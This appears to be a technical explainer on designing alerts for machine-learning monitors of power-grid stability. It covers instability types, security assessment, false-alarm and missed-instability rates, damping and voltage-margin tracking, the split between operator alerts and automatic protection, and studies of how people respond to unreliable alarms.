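# Designing alerts for machine-learning monitors of power-grid stability: false alarms, missed instabilities and operator response

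## Grid stability, control rooms and learned monitors

An electric power grid is stable when it can return to steady operation after a disturbance, such as a short circuit on a line or the sudden loss of a power station. Engineers usually test for this by simulating the disturbance, but a control room may not have time to do so. A machine-learning model trained on many simulated or recorded grid states can estimate more quickly whether the present state is stable, or would survive a given fault. Researchers call such models surrogates, classifiers or security rules; the term "learned monitor" covers all of them.

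A learned monitor can estimate the grid's stability in a fraction of a second, but the estimate is only useful if it leads to action on the grid. Either an automatic device acts on it, or an operator receives it as an alert, meaning any message meant to get the operator's attention. The operator then has to believe the alert and still have time to act. The time available depends on how the grid is failing.

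### How grids lose stability

The standard vocabulary comes from a task force of two engineering bodies, the IEEE and CIGRE. Hatziargyriou, Milanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability*, define stability as a grid's ability to reach a new equilibrium after a physical disturbance while staying practically intact. They sort failures by mechanism into four main kinds.

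The large generators on a grid must all turn in step, and rotor-angle instability is the loss of this synchronism. A generator's rotor turns at a steady speed when the torque from its turbine matches the braking torque from the grid. A short circuit near the power station removes much of the braking torque, so the rotor speeds up, and if the fault lasts too long, the generator falls out of step within seconds. The usual measure of this danger is the critical clearing time (CCT), the longest a fault can last without generators losing synchronism. If the circuit breakers need 0.10 seconds to cut off a faulty line and the CCT is 0.15 seconds, the generators stay in step with a margin of only 0.05 seconds.

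Voltage instability can be fast or slow. In the fast form, a fault slows down electric motors, which then draw more current and pull the voltage down further. Motors that drop below a critical speed stall, and the voltage may collapse within several seconds. The slow form takes minutes and often begins with the loss of a line or a generator. The remaining lines carry more current, voltages fall, and consumption falls with them. Transformers near the customers then automatically restore the local voltage. This also restores consumption, so the lines have to carry even more current. Eventually demand exceeds what the network can deliver.

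In *Data-driven methods for real-time dynamic stability assessment and control*, Hagmar (2022) points out that in the slow form of voltage instability, generators and other voltage-control equipment can hold voltages close to normal for a relatively long time after a disturbance. When the generators reach their current limits, voltages drop quickly, so even an accurate low-voltage alarm may leave operators too little time to respond.

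Frequency instability results from a large mismatch between generation and consumption. If a big power station trips, the frequency of the whole grid starts to fall. The inertia of the spinning generators slows the fall, automatic controls stop it within seconds, and further controls restore the frequency over minutes. Wind, solar and battery plants connect through power-electronic converters and do not supply inertia by themselves, so the frequency changes faster as they replace conventional generators.

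The fourth kind is oscillatory. Power swings back and forth between groups of generators, or between converters and the network, and the swings grow when damping is too weak. Hatziargyriou and colleagues divide these cases among several classes, including two they added in 2020 for resonance and converter controls. The frequencies range from well under ten cycles per second to thousands. In Xinjiang, China, wind turbines on a weak part of the grid have caused sustained oscillations of 20 to 40 cycles per second since 2014. The time available to respond varies just as widely. A swing that grows by 10 per cent with each cycle doubles in about seven cycles, which takes some 36 seconds when each cycle lasts five seconds and about a third of a second at 20 cycles per second.

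### Stable states and secure states

No grid can withstand every failure, so operators work from a list of contingencies, which are the faults or equipment losses that the grid is expected to survive. Under the usual rule, the N-1 criterion, a grid with N pieces of equipment in service must be able to lose any one of them and keep operating. In European law, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) defines this as a requirement that the elements still in operation after a contingency be able to cope with the new situation without exceeding operational limits.

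A secure state is one from which the grid would survive every contingency on the list. Any other state is insecure. An insecure state may still be stable, with the lights on, the voltages normal and nothing drifting, but one particular fault would bring the grid down. The regulation calls this an "alert state", unless operators have remedial actions that could deal with the consequences in time, in which case the grid is still in its normal state. In an "emergency state", the grid is already outside its limits. An alert is a message about the grid's condition, so the grid can be in an alert state without anybody receiving an alert.

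Working through the list of contingencies takes two kinds of analysis. Static analysis checks whether the grid would be within its limits once it had settled after a contingency. Dynamic security assessment (DSA) checks whether it would settle, usually by simulating the seconds or minutes after each contingency. Cremer and Strbac (2019), in *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment*, report that most operators did not run DSA in real time and kept to stricter static limits instead. This workaround is reasonable, but it reduces transmission capacity even when the extra margin is unnecessary, and it does not guarantee stability when the dynamics are unusual.

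### The control room

A small team of operators runs a transmission grid in shifts, day and night. In Europe they work for a company called a transmission system operator, and regulation requires real-time operating staff to be certified. A regional centre may recommend actions, but the company decides whether to follow them and remains responsible for its own area. In North America a transmission operator has the corresponding job, and a reliability coordinator oversees a wider region.

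Control-room operators are usually not specialists in stability. *Machine-Learning Approaches to Power-System Security Assessment* (Wehenkel, 1997) tabulates the settings in which companies assess security. For planning studies, months or years ahead, an expert is available. For operation within the day, an expert is "partly" available. For the seconds and minutes after a fault, the table lists no expert and, with one exception, no operator, so automatic equipment has to handle the response. The table is old, and staffing differs between companies, but it is a reason not to assume that whoever receives an alert can also judge the model behind it.

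Operators monitor the grid mostly through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects measurements every two to four seconds. A state estimator uses these measurements to calculate the most probable state of the whole network. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) take precisely synchronised readings at a much higher rate and can show oscillations that SCADA misses. These data trigger alarms when a breaker opens, a line is overloaded or a voltage is outside its band. Some control rooms also have alarms for dynamic problems. According to de Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control*, the French operator RTE runs a PMU-based system that tracks weakly damped oscillations and raises alarms in the control room, and this system recorded oscillations that preceded the Iberian blackout of 2025. The report, a digest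 of the papers accepted for CIGRE's 2026 conference session on grid operation, concludes that operators can no longer rely on "N-1 plus experience" alone.

Operators have fairly few ways to respond. They can redispatch, which means ordering some generators to produce more and others less to shift power flows away from the weak spot. They can switch lines, capacitor banks and reactors in or out, and change the voltage settings of generators. As a last resort, they can disconnect customers, which is called load shedding. Automatic protection schemes can take some of the same measures much faster, including load shedding and splitting the grid into separate parts. Hagmar notes that when instability develops quickly, these schemes are generally the only available response, because nobody could assess the situation and choose an action in time. Operators do have a chance to act when voltage instability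 develops slowly.

### Why simulation is too slow

A dynamic simulation moves through the period after a fault in small time steps and solves, at each step, equations that typically involve a few thousand variables. It has to do this for every contingency on the list. Hagmar collected published running times:

- At PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, a DSA platform worked through more than 3,000 contingencies every 15 minutes.
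- California's system operator needed 11 to 15 minutes for 60 contingencies.
- A research platform got through more than 4,000 contingencies, across six starting states of a very large test grid, in 200 seconds on average.

The figures are hard to compare because the models differ in detail and the computers in size. They do show that whether a run is too slow for real-time use depends on conditions. On a quiet afternoon, a 15-minute-old result may be good enough. The difficulty comes when the grid has just changed, because the last completed run describes its earlier state.

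Several other factors increase the running time. Finding out how far the grid is from its limit, rather than just whether it is secure, takes repeated simulations with increasing stress or longer faults. Operators also want to know what a second loss would do after the first, and a grid with 1,000 elements has almost 500,000 possible pairs. Converters also require finer models, which follow the electrical waveforms themselves. A presentation published by ESIG, an association for the integration of renewable energy, describes a control-room DSA tool that uses such models and starts a new cycle every 30 to 60 minutes.

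### How engineers build a learned monitor

With a learned monitor, the slow work is done in advance. Cremer and Strbac divide this preparation into four steps: building a database, pre-processing it, training the model, and validating and updating the model.

The database starts with a large set of grid states, which are combinations of load, generation, power flows and lines in service. Engineers take these states from historical records, random sampling around those records, or both. They then run the full simulation for each state under each contingency of interest and attach the result as a label. The label may be "secure" or "insecure", or a number such as the CCT. For instance, *Explainable machine learning for real time frequency stability assessment* (Papadopoulos, Kilembe and colleagues, 2026) trains models to predict the lowest frequency the grid would reach after a given disturbance.

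Insecure states are rare in ordinary operation, and a model trained on few of them learns little about the boundary between secure and insecure states. Wehenkel therefore recommended deliberately over-representing the insecure region in the sample. Pre-processing can correct the balance further, such as by creating artificial insecure examples that lie between real ones. It also discards measurements that add no information.

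Engineers then train a model. The oldest type widely studied for this purpose is the decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests on measured quantities. For example, a tree might test whether the flow on the northern corridor is above 900 megawatts and, if so, whether the reactive power reserve in the south is below a certain level. The last answer leads to a verdict of "secure" or "insecure", and an engineer can read the whole path and challenge it. Neural networks and large collections of trees can represent more complicated boundaries between secure and insecure states, but they are harder to read. Some teams train one model per contingency, and others train a single model for many. In both cases, the model commonly produces a score or a probability, and a threshold determines whether it triggers an alert.

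Finally, the engineers test the model on states held out of training, connect it to the live state estimate or PMU data, and retrain it when the grid changes.

This procedure has two weaknesses. First, the labels come from a simulator, so at best the monitor reproduces the simulator's answers, including its mistakes. De Oliveira and colleagues summarise a study of the Chilean blackout of February 2025 that found that the grid's recorded behaviour differed from the response of a system fully compliant with the technical rules. A monitor trained on the compliant system would presumably have overestimated the grid's stability that day. Second, the model has a basis for its estimates only where the database has examples. Hagmar's design deals with this by running a few real simulations to confirm each neural-network estimate. On a test system, this still cut the computing time for a security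 margin by about 70 per cent.

A learned model can also work without alerts. *Small-Signal Stability Oriented Real-Time Operation of Power Systems with a High Penetration* (2025) discusses using such models as constraints in the optimisation programs that operate the grid, so that the programs avoid unstable schedules from the start. Operators then don't have to be persuaded to act, but someone still has to decide how much to trust the constraint.

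### From decision trees to control rooms

Wehenkel credits Tom Dy Liacco with the idea of using statistical pattern recognition for real-time security assessment. Dy Liacco proposed it in the late 1960s because simulation took too long, which is still the reason people give today. In the mid-1980s he and two colleagues suggested also using it to extract readable rules about why a grid becomes insecure. Decision trees suited that purpose well, and researchers studied them extensively over the following decade. Even so, Wehenkel reported in 1997 that there were no large-scale industrial applications. Wehenkel blamed weak learning methods and slow simulation, but considered both problems solved and expected some large power companies to start using the methods soon.

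This turned out to be too hopeful. In 2019, Cremer and Strbac cited studies and tests at a few operators, including work in Canada and the European project iTesla, which had promising results but left problems unsolved. Three years later, Hagmar knew of very few cases in which operators had put machine learning into their monitoring and control systems. Hagmar attributes this more to incentives than to computing: blackouts are so expensive that operators prefer a robust method that always works to one that is better on average but sometimes fails, and learned models are least certain in conditions missing from their training.

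By 2026 at least one national operator, Terna, which runs the Italian transmission grid, had reported practical experience with a learned stability monitor. *Practical implementation and Operational Experience of Machine Learning Surrogate Model for Real-Time* (Giannuzzi, 2026) describes a model that classifies the current state of the grid. It combines a deep neural network with XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Terna demonstrates the model in three real-time applications for its national control room. The CIGRE report by De Oliveira and colleagues also describes it as a working aid to control-room decisions. The two accounts are not independent, because Giannuzzi works for Terna and co-wrote the CIGRE report.

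Other learned stability tools in the same report seem to be at an earlier stage. They include a proposed early warning of oscillations in Great Britain, which applies machine learning to PMU data, and a German project that combines conventional DSA with a learned anomaly detector. The report covers one committee's 84 conference papers, so it may well miss deployments that nobody wrote up. The committee lists as an open question for discussion how machine learning can support real-time DSA without losing traceability, validation and operators' trust. Much of the DSA that operators run is still simulation. *Assessing the dynamic stability of the Slovenian power system* (Škrlec, Lasnik and Rudež, 2026) describes one such tool.

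Several of the AI systems that de Oliveira and colleagues list address congestion, voltage settings or reserves and do not estimate whether the grid would survive a fault, so counting every use of AI in a control room would overstate the progress in stability monitoring. Congestion advisers forecast which lines will be overloaded or suggest how to relieve them; one example is GridOptions, which proposes switching actions. In the Nagano region of Japan, a controller built on neural networks and random forests recommends voltage settings, and in operation it has reduced how often equipment has to switch. An American system operator uses machine-learning forecasts of uncertainty to decide how much reserve to hold. These tools have reached operation, but operators tend to have more time to correct their errors than those of a stability monitor, because they can often take some minutes to relieve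 an overloaded line but must respond faster when a generator is losing synchronism.

aLLarMa, the language-model assistant in the CIGRE report, translates an operator's question about alarms into a query on a database of the network, using only query templates that its designers have checked beforehand. It helps operators find information about existing alarms. More ambitious proposals would have language-model agents plan and act on the grid. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed such proposals and found that the benchmarks researchers use to validate them do not match the demands of real operation.

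### The four outcomes of a warning

A monitor responds correctly when it raises an alert for an insecure grid state or raises none for a secure one. It can make two kinds of error: a missed instability, when the state is insecure but it raises no alert, and a false alarm, when the state is secure but it raises one.

How often false alarms and missed instabilities occur depends heavily on how rare insecure states are. Vaccaro (2025), in *AI-enabled Data-driven tools for Proactive Dynamic Security Analysis of Power Transmission Systems*, used a data set for the Italian grid with 642 insecure states out of about 52,000, or 1.2 per cent. The table applies that share to 10,000 states and a hypothetical monitor that correctly classifies 95 per cent of secure states and 95 per cent of insecure ones, which are plausible rates.

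| | State is insecure | State is secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 114 | 494 (false alarms) | 608 |
| No alert | 6 (missed instabilities) | 9,386 | 9,392 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of insecure states that the monitor flags: 114 out of 120, or 95 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of secure states for which it raises an alert: 494 out of 9,880, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be justified: 114 out of 608, or about 19 per cent. So this seemingly good monitor is wrong in four out of five of its alerts. If *r* is recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of states that are insecure, then

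precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, and precision depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. Cutting that rate from 5 to 1 per cent in the example, with recall unchanged, would raise precision to just over half.

Overall accuracy, the share of all states that the monitor classifies correctly, shows none of this. It is 95 per cent in the example, but a device that never raised an alert would score 98.8 per cent. Cremer and Strbac point out that average accuracy treats the two errors as equally serious, although missing an insecure state is much worse than a false alarm. This difference is the argument for choosing the threshold according to the harm each error causes.

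The table counts each state separately, but operators experience a run of insecure states as one episode. Insecure states do come in runs. Vaccaro found that a model using only the last 20 security labels forecast the next step far better than models based on market data. The 114 justified alerts might therefore belong to a few afternoons. The 494 false ones could be similarly bunched or scattered over the whole year, and these two patterns would affect operators quite differently.

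Operators also have little opportunity to find out which alerts were justified. An alert about an insecure state is correct if a listed contingency *would* bring the grid down, but on most days that contingency does not occur. If the operator redispatches in response, the state changes, and what happens next no longer shows whether the alert was correct. Usually no disturbance follows either a justified alert or a false alarm, and only a full simulation of the flagged state, run afterwards, can distinguish them.

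## Choosing which dangers to alert on, given the time left to act

A monitor can detect many dangers that operators can do nothing about, so its designers have to decide which ones should trigger an alert. An alert makes sense only if the operator can do something useful before the danger arrives, which depends on both how early the monitor detects the problem and how long the remedy takes.

### What counts as an alarm

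Oil refineries and chemical plants have long had to deal with too many alarms, and their standards contain a useful test. According to *When is an alarm not an alarm*, an article by the safety consultancy exida, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 both define an alarm as a sound or visible signal that informs the operator of "an equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". Many messages on alarm screens fail this test. The article's examples include events stored for later analysis, messages meant for a maintenance technician, and notices that a step in an automated sequence has finished.

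Britain's safety regulator, HSE, says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and should leave operators enough time to carry it out. For more detail, HSE refers readers to EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems first published in 1999 by an association of industrial equipment users.

In these standards, "alert" means only an abnormal condition that deserves attention but does not qualify as an alarm. For learned monitors, the word keeps its broader meaning, and the alarm test is a good way to decide which alerts to send.

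IEC 62682 also has a term for the time available, "allowable response time". The OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms*, a glossary from an industrial-software body, defines it as the longest time the operator can take, after the alarm, to start a corrective action that still avoids the consequence. The remedy then needs time to work. Suppose a transmission corridor will become insecure in 20 minutes, and the remedy is to lower a power station's output by 100 megawatts at 10 megawatts a minute. The reduction takes 10 minutes, leaving the operator 10 minutes to read the alert, check it and call the station. If the remedy is a capacitor bank that switches in within seconds, the operator has almost the full 20 minutes. Designers therefore need to know the remedy before they can tell whether a danger deserves an alert.

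IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) does not cover power grids, and its test for what warrants an alarm fits them imperfectly. An overfilling tank will overflow unless somebody acts, but an insecure grid usually keeps running. An insecure state arguably still meets that test, because it is abnormal and the operator has to respond before a fault occurs.

### Three kinds of monitor

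Monitors differ in what they measure and in how much warning they can give.

| Monitor | Input | Output | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening before a fault | Estimated state of the grid and a list of contingencies | A verdict for each contingency, or a margin such as the CCT | Unknown if the state is already insecure; often minutes or hours if the margin is shrinking slowly |
| Prediction after a fault | Measurements from just before and after the fault | Whether the grid will settle | From about a second to several minutes |
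| Continuous tracking | PMU measurements | Damping ratio or voltage margin | Minutes to hours while stress builds up, but little after a sudden loss |

### Screening before a fault

To judge whether a generator could lose synchronism after a short circuit, the monitor estimates the critical clearing time (CCT) from the present state of the grid and compares it with the time the protection needs to clear the fault. Mešter (2026), in *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability*, calculates the CCT for a single 500-megawatt generator connected to a large grid as 206 milliseconds at 80 per cent of the generator's rating, 180 at full rating and 154 at 120 per cent. With a clearing time of 80 milliseconds, which Mešter uses elsewhere in the paper, the generator would stay synchronized in all three cases, but the margin would shrink from 126 milliseconds at the lowest load to 74 at the highest.

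The CCT alone does not show how long this margin will last. Mešter points out that real-time DSA gives a green or red verdict on the present state, and proposes estimating the time left as well:

time left = (critical loading − present loading) / rate of increase.

The critical loading is the point at which the critical clearing time (CCT) has fallen to the actual clearing time, so that the breakers would be too slow. In Mešter's example, it is 1.61 times a reference loading. The time left before reaching it was 33 seconds in a slow cascade, 16 in a medium one and 6 in a fast one, none of which would be enough for a redispatch. These cascade rates are in line with the Iberian blackout of 2025, in which the grid went from a secure state to collapse in about 78 seconds. An ordinary rise in demand would leave the operator more time. At a loading of 1.41, rising by 0.01 a minute, the operator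 would have 20 minutes.

The formula assumes that the loading changes slowly compared with the generators' swings, so a sudden line outage would make its result out of date. The method is exact only for a single generator. On a standard test grid with 39 nodes, a simplified version came within 6 per cent of the simulated critical clearing time (CCT) and erred on the safe side. Mešter suggests that machine-learning models could be trained to estimate the time left directly.

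If the grid is already insecure, the time left to act is unknown, because the fault that would destabilize it could come in the next second or not for years. The operator will usually have time to act first. If that fault happens once a year on average, the chance of it happening in a given 15 minutes is about 1 in 35,000. A storm can raise that chance a great deal, which makes a quick response more valuable.

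Operators often work with a limit on the power flowing between two areas. According to Hagmar, they calculate the most that the grid could carry while still meeting the security criterion, then subtract a reliability margin for unplanned flows, emergency exchanges and errors in data and models. If the calculated maximum is 2,000 megawatts and the margin is 200, the limit is 1,800. A learned monitor can update the maximum as conditions change and raise an alert when the flow gets close to the limit.

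The operator would then take preventive action by redispatching generation or switching lines. Segundo Sevilla, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Spatio-temporal Data-Driven and Machine Learning based Applications for Transmission Systems*, give the next 15 minutes as an example of the period this covers. They note that optimising these actions under full stability constraints takes too much computing to do online, so a fast stability assessment does not ensure that the operator can quickly work out what to do.

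### Prediction after a fault

After a fault, the monitor has to predict where the grid is heading instead of assessing a list of possible contingencies. Hagmar built such a predictor for slow voltage instability using a recurrent neural network, a type of model that processes measurements in sequence. Its input is the last 60 seconds of voltages and power flows, measured once a second.

Hagmar trained the network on 135,000 simulated cases from a Nordic test grid, each lasting up to 560 seconds. A case was labelled stable if every transmission voltage was at or above its nominal value at the end of the simulation, and an emergency if any was below 90 per cent of it. Cases in between formed a middle class, and the network also had to assign these to one of three areas so that operators would know where to act.

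When the grid lost one piece of equipment, the network misclassified many cases at the moment of the fault because the voltage dip looked like the start of a collapse. It classified every case correctly from the next reading on. The harder test had 10,000 cases in which the grid lost a second piece of equipment 10 to 30 seconds after the first. In Hagmar's results, taken 14 to 34 seconds after the second loss, 6,659 cases were heading for an emergency. The network classified 6,649 of these correctly and none as stable. It gave a false warning in 63 of the 1,210 stable cases, or about 5 per cent.

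After the second loss, the network took 6.6 seconds on average to settle on the correct output, or 10.7 seconds when measurements arrived only every five seconds. If the voltage takes three minutes to collapse, the operator still has most of that time to switch in capacitors or reduce consumption in the affected area. There is also time to delay the alert a few seconds until the output settles, which would remove the error at the moment of the fault.

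These results come from a simulator with constant load and generation between faults, and Hagmar expects lower accuracy on a real grid. The method also needs fresh measurements every few seconds. Hagmar recommends PMUs for this, since a conventional state estimator may be too slow.

### Tracking oscillation damping

Groups of generators in distant parts of a grid constantly swing slightly against each other. Each pattern of swinging is called a mode, and operators want to know how quickly its swings die away. The size of a swing changes over time in proportion to e^(σt), where σ is negative if the swing is dying away. If ω is the speed of the oscillation in radians per second, the damping ratio is

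ζ = −σ / √(σ² + ω²).

*Oscillation Analysis for Monitoring And Mitigation* (2021), a reference document from NERC, the North American reliability body, gives a formula relating the damping ratio to how quickly swings shrink. At a damping ratio of 10 per cent, each swing is about 47 per cent smaller than the one before. At 3 per cent, it is only 17 per cent smaller, and at zero the swings stay the same size.

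Control rooms estimate damping with software called a mode meter, which fits a mathematical model to the small movements that random changes in consumption cause in the grid. Its input is commonly the difference in frequency between two places at opposite ends of the mode. A reliable estimate needs 10 to 20 minutes of data, according to a survey of monitoring tools by PNNL, a US government laboratory. Mode meters use signal processing rather than learning from labelled grid states, but a machine-learning monitor of damping would need similar alert rules.

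Suppose the fit gives σ = −0.05 per second for a mode with a four-second cycle. Then ω is 1.57 radians per second and the damping ratio is about 3.2 per cent. PNNL describes a mode as well damped above 10 per cent and as a concern below 3 to 5 per cent. In planning studies, the grid operators of New England and Texas require at least 3 per cent and New York's requires at least 5 per cent, so this mode would fail only in New York.

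A single low estimate is not enough for an alert. According to PNNL, organisations generally become concerned when damping stays low for more than 15 to 20 minutes. They have good reason to wait, because several things can make the estimate wrong:

- **Noise.** The movements that the mode meter analyses are very small. NERC notes that damping estimates vary more than frequency estimates. In the example above, an error of just 0.016 in σ shifts the damping ratio by a whole percentage point.
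- **Disturbances.** A sudden event breaks the assumption that only random changes in consumption are moving the grid. Follum and Wold (2024), in *Avoiding Bias in Mode Estimates Due to Transients*, examined 21 cases in which this had biased a conventional mode meter. Their modified version avoided the bias, but in one example a second disturbance still misled it.
- **Forced oscillations.** A faulty controller or a cyclic load can push the grid back and forth at a steady rhythm. The resulting swing does not die away, so the mode meter may report almost no damping even when the grid's own damping is healthy.

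Natural and forced oscillations need different remedies. For a poorly damped natural mode, operators reduce long-distance transfers, redispatch generation or reconfigure the network. In simulations, PNNL found that lower flows on the lines between regions improve damping, although the effect depends on where operators make the change. For a forced oscillation, the direct remedy is to find the source and disconnect it or change its output.

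Alam (2022) explains in *NERC Oscillation Analysis for Monitoring and Mitigation* that a forced oscillation can spread across a whole grid if it matches the frequency of a poorly damped mode and starts near one end of it. In 2019, a loose connection in the controls of a Florida power station caused swings of 50 megawatts as far away as the north-eastern United States.

Other measurements can help distinguish these cases. Forced oscillations usually come with harmonics, which are weaker swings at multiples of the main frequency. Low natural damping usually coincides with stress on the grid, such as heavy transfers or lines out of service. The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the grid in the Pacific Northwest, has designed an alarm that combines damping estimates with signs of stress. A low damping estimate on a lightly loaded grid is therefore more likely to go to an engineer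 than to an operator.

ISO New England, the region's grid operator, instead flags any sustained, high-energy oscillation without first deciding whether it is natural or forced, and then looks for the source. PNNL reports that its system has processed thousands of events, most of them forced. Maslennikov stresses in *Online Oscillations Analysis at ISO New England* that operators need to know whether the source is in their own area, because they cannot remove a source outside it. This seems the better choice for ISO New England, since nearly all its oscillations are forced and operators can use the location to work out whom to call.

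The time a damping alert leaves the operator depends on what happens next. A mode with 3 per cent damping is stable, but an outage could push the damping below zero. At minus 1 per cent, a swing with a four-second cycle doubles about every 44 seconds, so a 50-megawatt swing would reach 800 megawatts in about three minutes. A mode meter that needs 10 minutes of data would probably miss this. Faster detectors can raise an alarm once the oscillation's energy has stayed above a threshold for a set time, but by then the operator has few options.

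The damping alert therefore has to come before the outage. PNNL warns against operating a grid so close to the limit that losing one component could make the damping negative, as happened in the western North American blackout of August 1996. If studies show that the worst listed outage would reduce damping by 4 percentage points, an alert at 3 per cent is too late. The threshold should be 4 per cent plus a margin for error.

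### Tracking the voltage margin

PMUs can also show how close a part of the grid is to voltage collapse. One method in PNNL's survey compares the impedance of the load at a substation, or how strongly it opposes the flow of current, with the impedance of the network that supplies it. The network delivers the most power when the two are equal. Beyond that point the voltage becomes unstable, so the difference between the two impedances is the margin.

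Suppose the load impedance is 50 ohms and the network impedance is 20 ohms, which gives a margin of 30 ohms. If growing demand lowers the load impedance to 40 and a line then trips, raising the network impedance to 30, the margin falls to 10. The alert threshold should be larger than the margin that would be lost in the worst listed contingency. If another outage would add 12 ohms to the network impedance, a margin of 10 is already insecure, even though the grid is still stable.

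The power company Southern California Edison shows this impedance margin on a control-room dashboard. When the margin shrinks over minutes or hours as demand rises, operators have time to switch in capacitors, raise generator voltages or reduce transfers. They have less time if it drops suddenly. Hagmar (2020), in *Data-driven methods for real-time voltage stability assessment*, cautions that static methods generally detect voltage instability only once it is fairly well developed, so an impedance margin is useful alongside screening but a poor substitute for it.

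### What to leave to automatic protection

A fast model does not help an operator if the grid fails faster than a person can respond. Suppose breakers clear a short circuit after 0.1 seconds, and at 0.4 seconds a model correctly predicts that a generator will lose synchronism, which happens at 1.5 seconds. An automatic scheme could use the remaining 1.1 seconds to disconnect a generator or shed load, but an operator would barely have time to notice the message.

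Research models for this purpose already exist. For example, *Universal Transient Stability Analysis* (2025) describes one that predicts how generators will swing after a fault, using data from a limited number of PMUs.

How work is divided between operators and automatic schemes is likely to matter more as converters replace conventional generators. Segundo Sevilla and colleagues report that machine learning separated secure from insecure states more easily in a test grid with low inertia, with accuracy up to 40 per cent higher. They also see its speed as a greater advantage there, because events unfold faster. Faster events also leave operators less time to act after a fault, so operators benefit mainly from better screening beforehand.

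The operator can help prevent a fast collapse only by acting before the fault. At that stage, the risk of losing synchronism shows up as a CCT too close to the clearing time, and an alert gives the operator time to lower the generator's output. If the fault still occurs, automatic protection deals with it, and the monitor should then screen the new state of the grid. Under the standards' definition, an insecure state needs an alarm, but the operation of the protection alone does not.

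Slow voltage collapse can involve both an alert to the operator first and an automatic scheme that acts at the last moment when shedding load would still work. The choice between the two can also change over time. PNNL's procedure for improving damping starts when an operator recognises the need for action, but the laboratory notes that a protection scheme could carry it out automatically.

### Alert, automatic action or log entry

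The table applies these rules to typical findings. A log entry is a record for engineers to review later and sends no message to the operator.

| What the monitor has found | Time left | What the operator could usefully do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grid is secure and its margin is steady | No deadline | Nothing | Log entry |
| A listed contingency would cause instability, but has not happened | Unknown | Redispatch or reduce transfers | Alert |
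| The margin will run out in 20 minutes at the present rate | 20 minutes | Redispatch or reduce transfers | Alert |
| The margin will run out in 20 seconds at the present rate | 20 seconds | Almost nothing | Automatic action |
| After a fault, a generator is about to lose synchronism | About a second | Nothing | Automatic action, then new screening |
| After a fault, voltage is heading for a slow collapse | Minutes | Switch in capacitors or shed load | Alert, with automatic action as a backup |
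| Damping looks low for a few minutes on an unstressed grid | No clear deadline | Nothing yet | Log entry |
| Damping stays low for 15 to 20 minutes, or is low on a stressed grid | Unknown; a few minutes if an outage makes damping negative | Reduce transfers or redispatch | Alert |
| A large forced oscillation has its source in the operator's area | Varies | Disconnect the source or change its output | Alert |
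| A large forced oscillation has its source elsewhere | Varies | Call the neighbouring operator and reduce transfers if needed | Alert |
| A small forced oscillation has its source elsewhere | No clear deadline | Nothing | Log entry |

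## How people respond to alarms that are sometimes wrong

Once designers know which dangers deserve an alert, they have to decide how often the monitor may be wrong, which depends on how people respond to an alarm they know is unreliable. Psychologists usually study this by giving people several computer tasks at once, with an imperfect alarm to help with one of them. Most of the participants described below were university students who worked with a simulated plant or aircraft for about an hour or less. The results are therefore a good guide to how false alarms, misses and workload change behaviour, but a poor guide to how often a certified grid operator would ignore an alert with a blackout at stake.

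### Compliance and reliance

Researchers commonly use Joachim Meyer's distinction from the early 2000s between compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is assuming that all is well when none does. An operator who redispatches as soon as the monitor flags a corridor is complying, while one who stops checking the corridor's margin because the monitor has raised no alarm is relying on it.

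Meyer argued that false alarms mainly damage compliance, because people learn that an alarm often means nothing and respond late or not at all (the cry-wolf effect). Misses mainly damage reliance, because people learn that problems can occur without an alarm and spend more time watching the data themselves. Compliance should therefore rise and fall with the alarm's precision, and reliance with its negative predictive value, the share of silences that are justified. The example monitor in the first section had a precision of 19 per cent and a negative predictive value of 99.9 per cent, so Meyer's theory predicts that operators would come to doubt its alerts but trust it when it is silent.

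Both figures depend on how common the danger is. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) used this fact to design the experiments in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. Their alarm always caught 80 per cent of faulty products and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of sound ones. The share of alarms that were correct fell from 90 per cent when 81 per cent of the products were faulty to 10 per cent when 5 per cent were faulty.

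### Alarms that people cannot check

In the first of their four experiments, Manzey and colleagues had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered chemicals, which took some mental arithmetic, and inspected containers of the finished product, which arrived at a rate of about six a minute. An alarm system showed a red light when it detected a fault and a green light when it did not. The students had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, and they could not check whether the light was correct. They earned two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one.

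Each student worked with an alarm whose precision was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent. They first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every mistake, and then learned the alarm's true figures. In the second of two test rounds, students acted on about 16 per cent of alarms when precision was 10 per cent, and on almost all of them when it was 70 or 90 per cent.

Individual students varied widely around these averages. Of the 35 whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on nearly all of them. Earlier researchers had described the mixed behaviour as probability matching, in which people who expect 30 per cent of alarms to be true act on about 30 per cent. The students with mixed strategies tended to act more often than probability matching would predict, responding to 20 per cent of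 alarms when 10 per cent were true and to 66 per cent when 50 per cent were true.

Ignoring the alarms was the better strategy in this game. At a precision of 10 per cent, students gained an average of 1.6 points by ignoring an alarm and lost 1.6 by acting on it. Ignoring alarms also left them more time to order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect can therefore be a sensible response to incentives rather than carelessness.

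Grid operators have different incentives from the students. If a missed instability costs 100 times as much as an unnecessary redispatch, acting on alerts pays off as long as more than about 1 per cent of them are correct. That would be a reason for operators to comply more than the students did. But a redispatch takes work and money, while the students only had to click, and this could make operators comply less.

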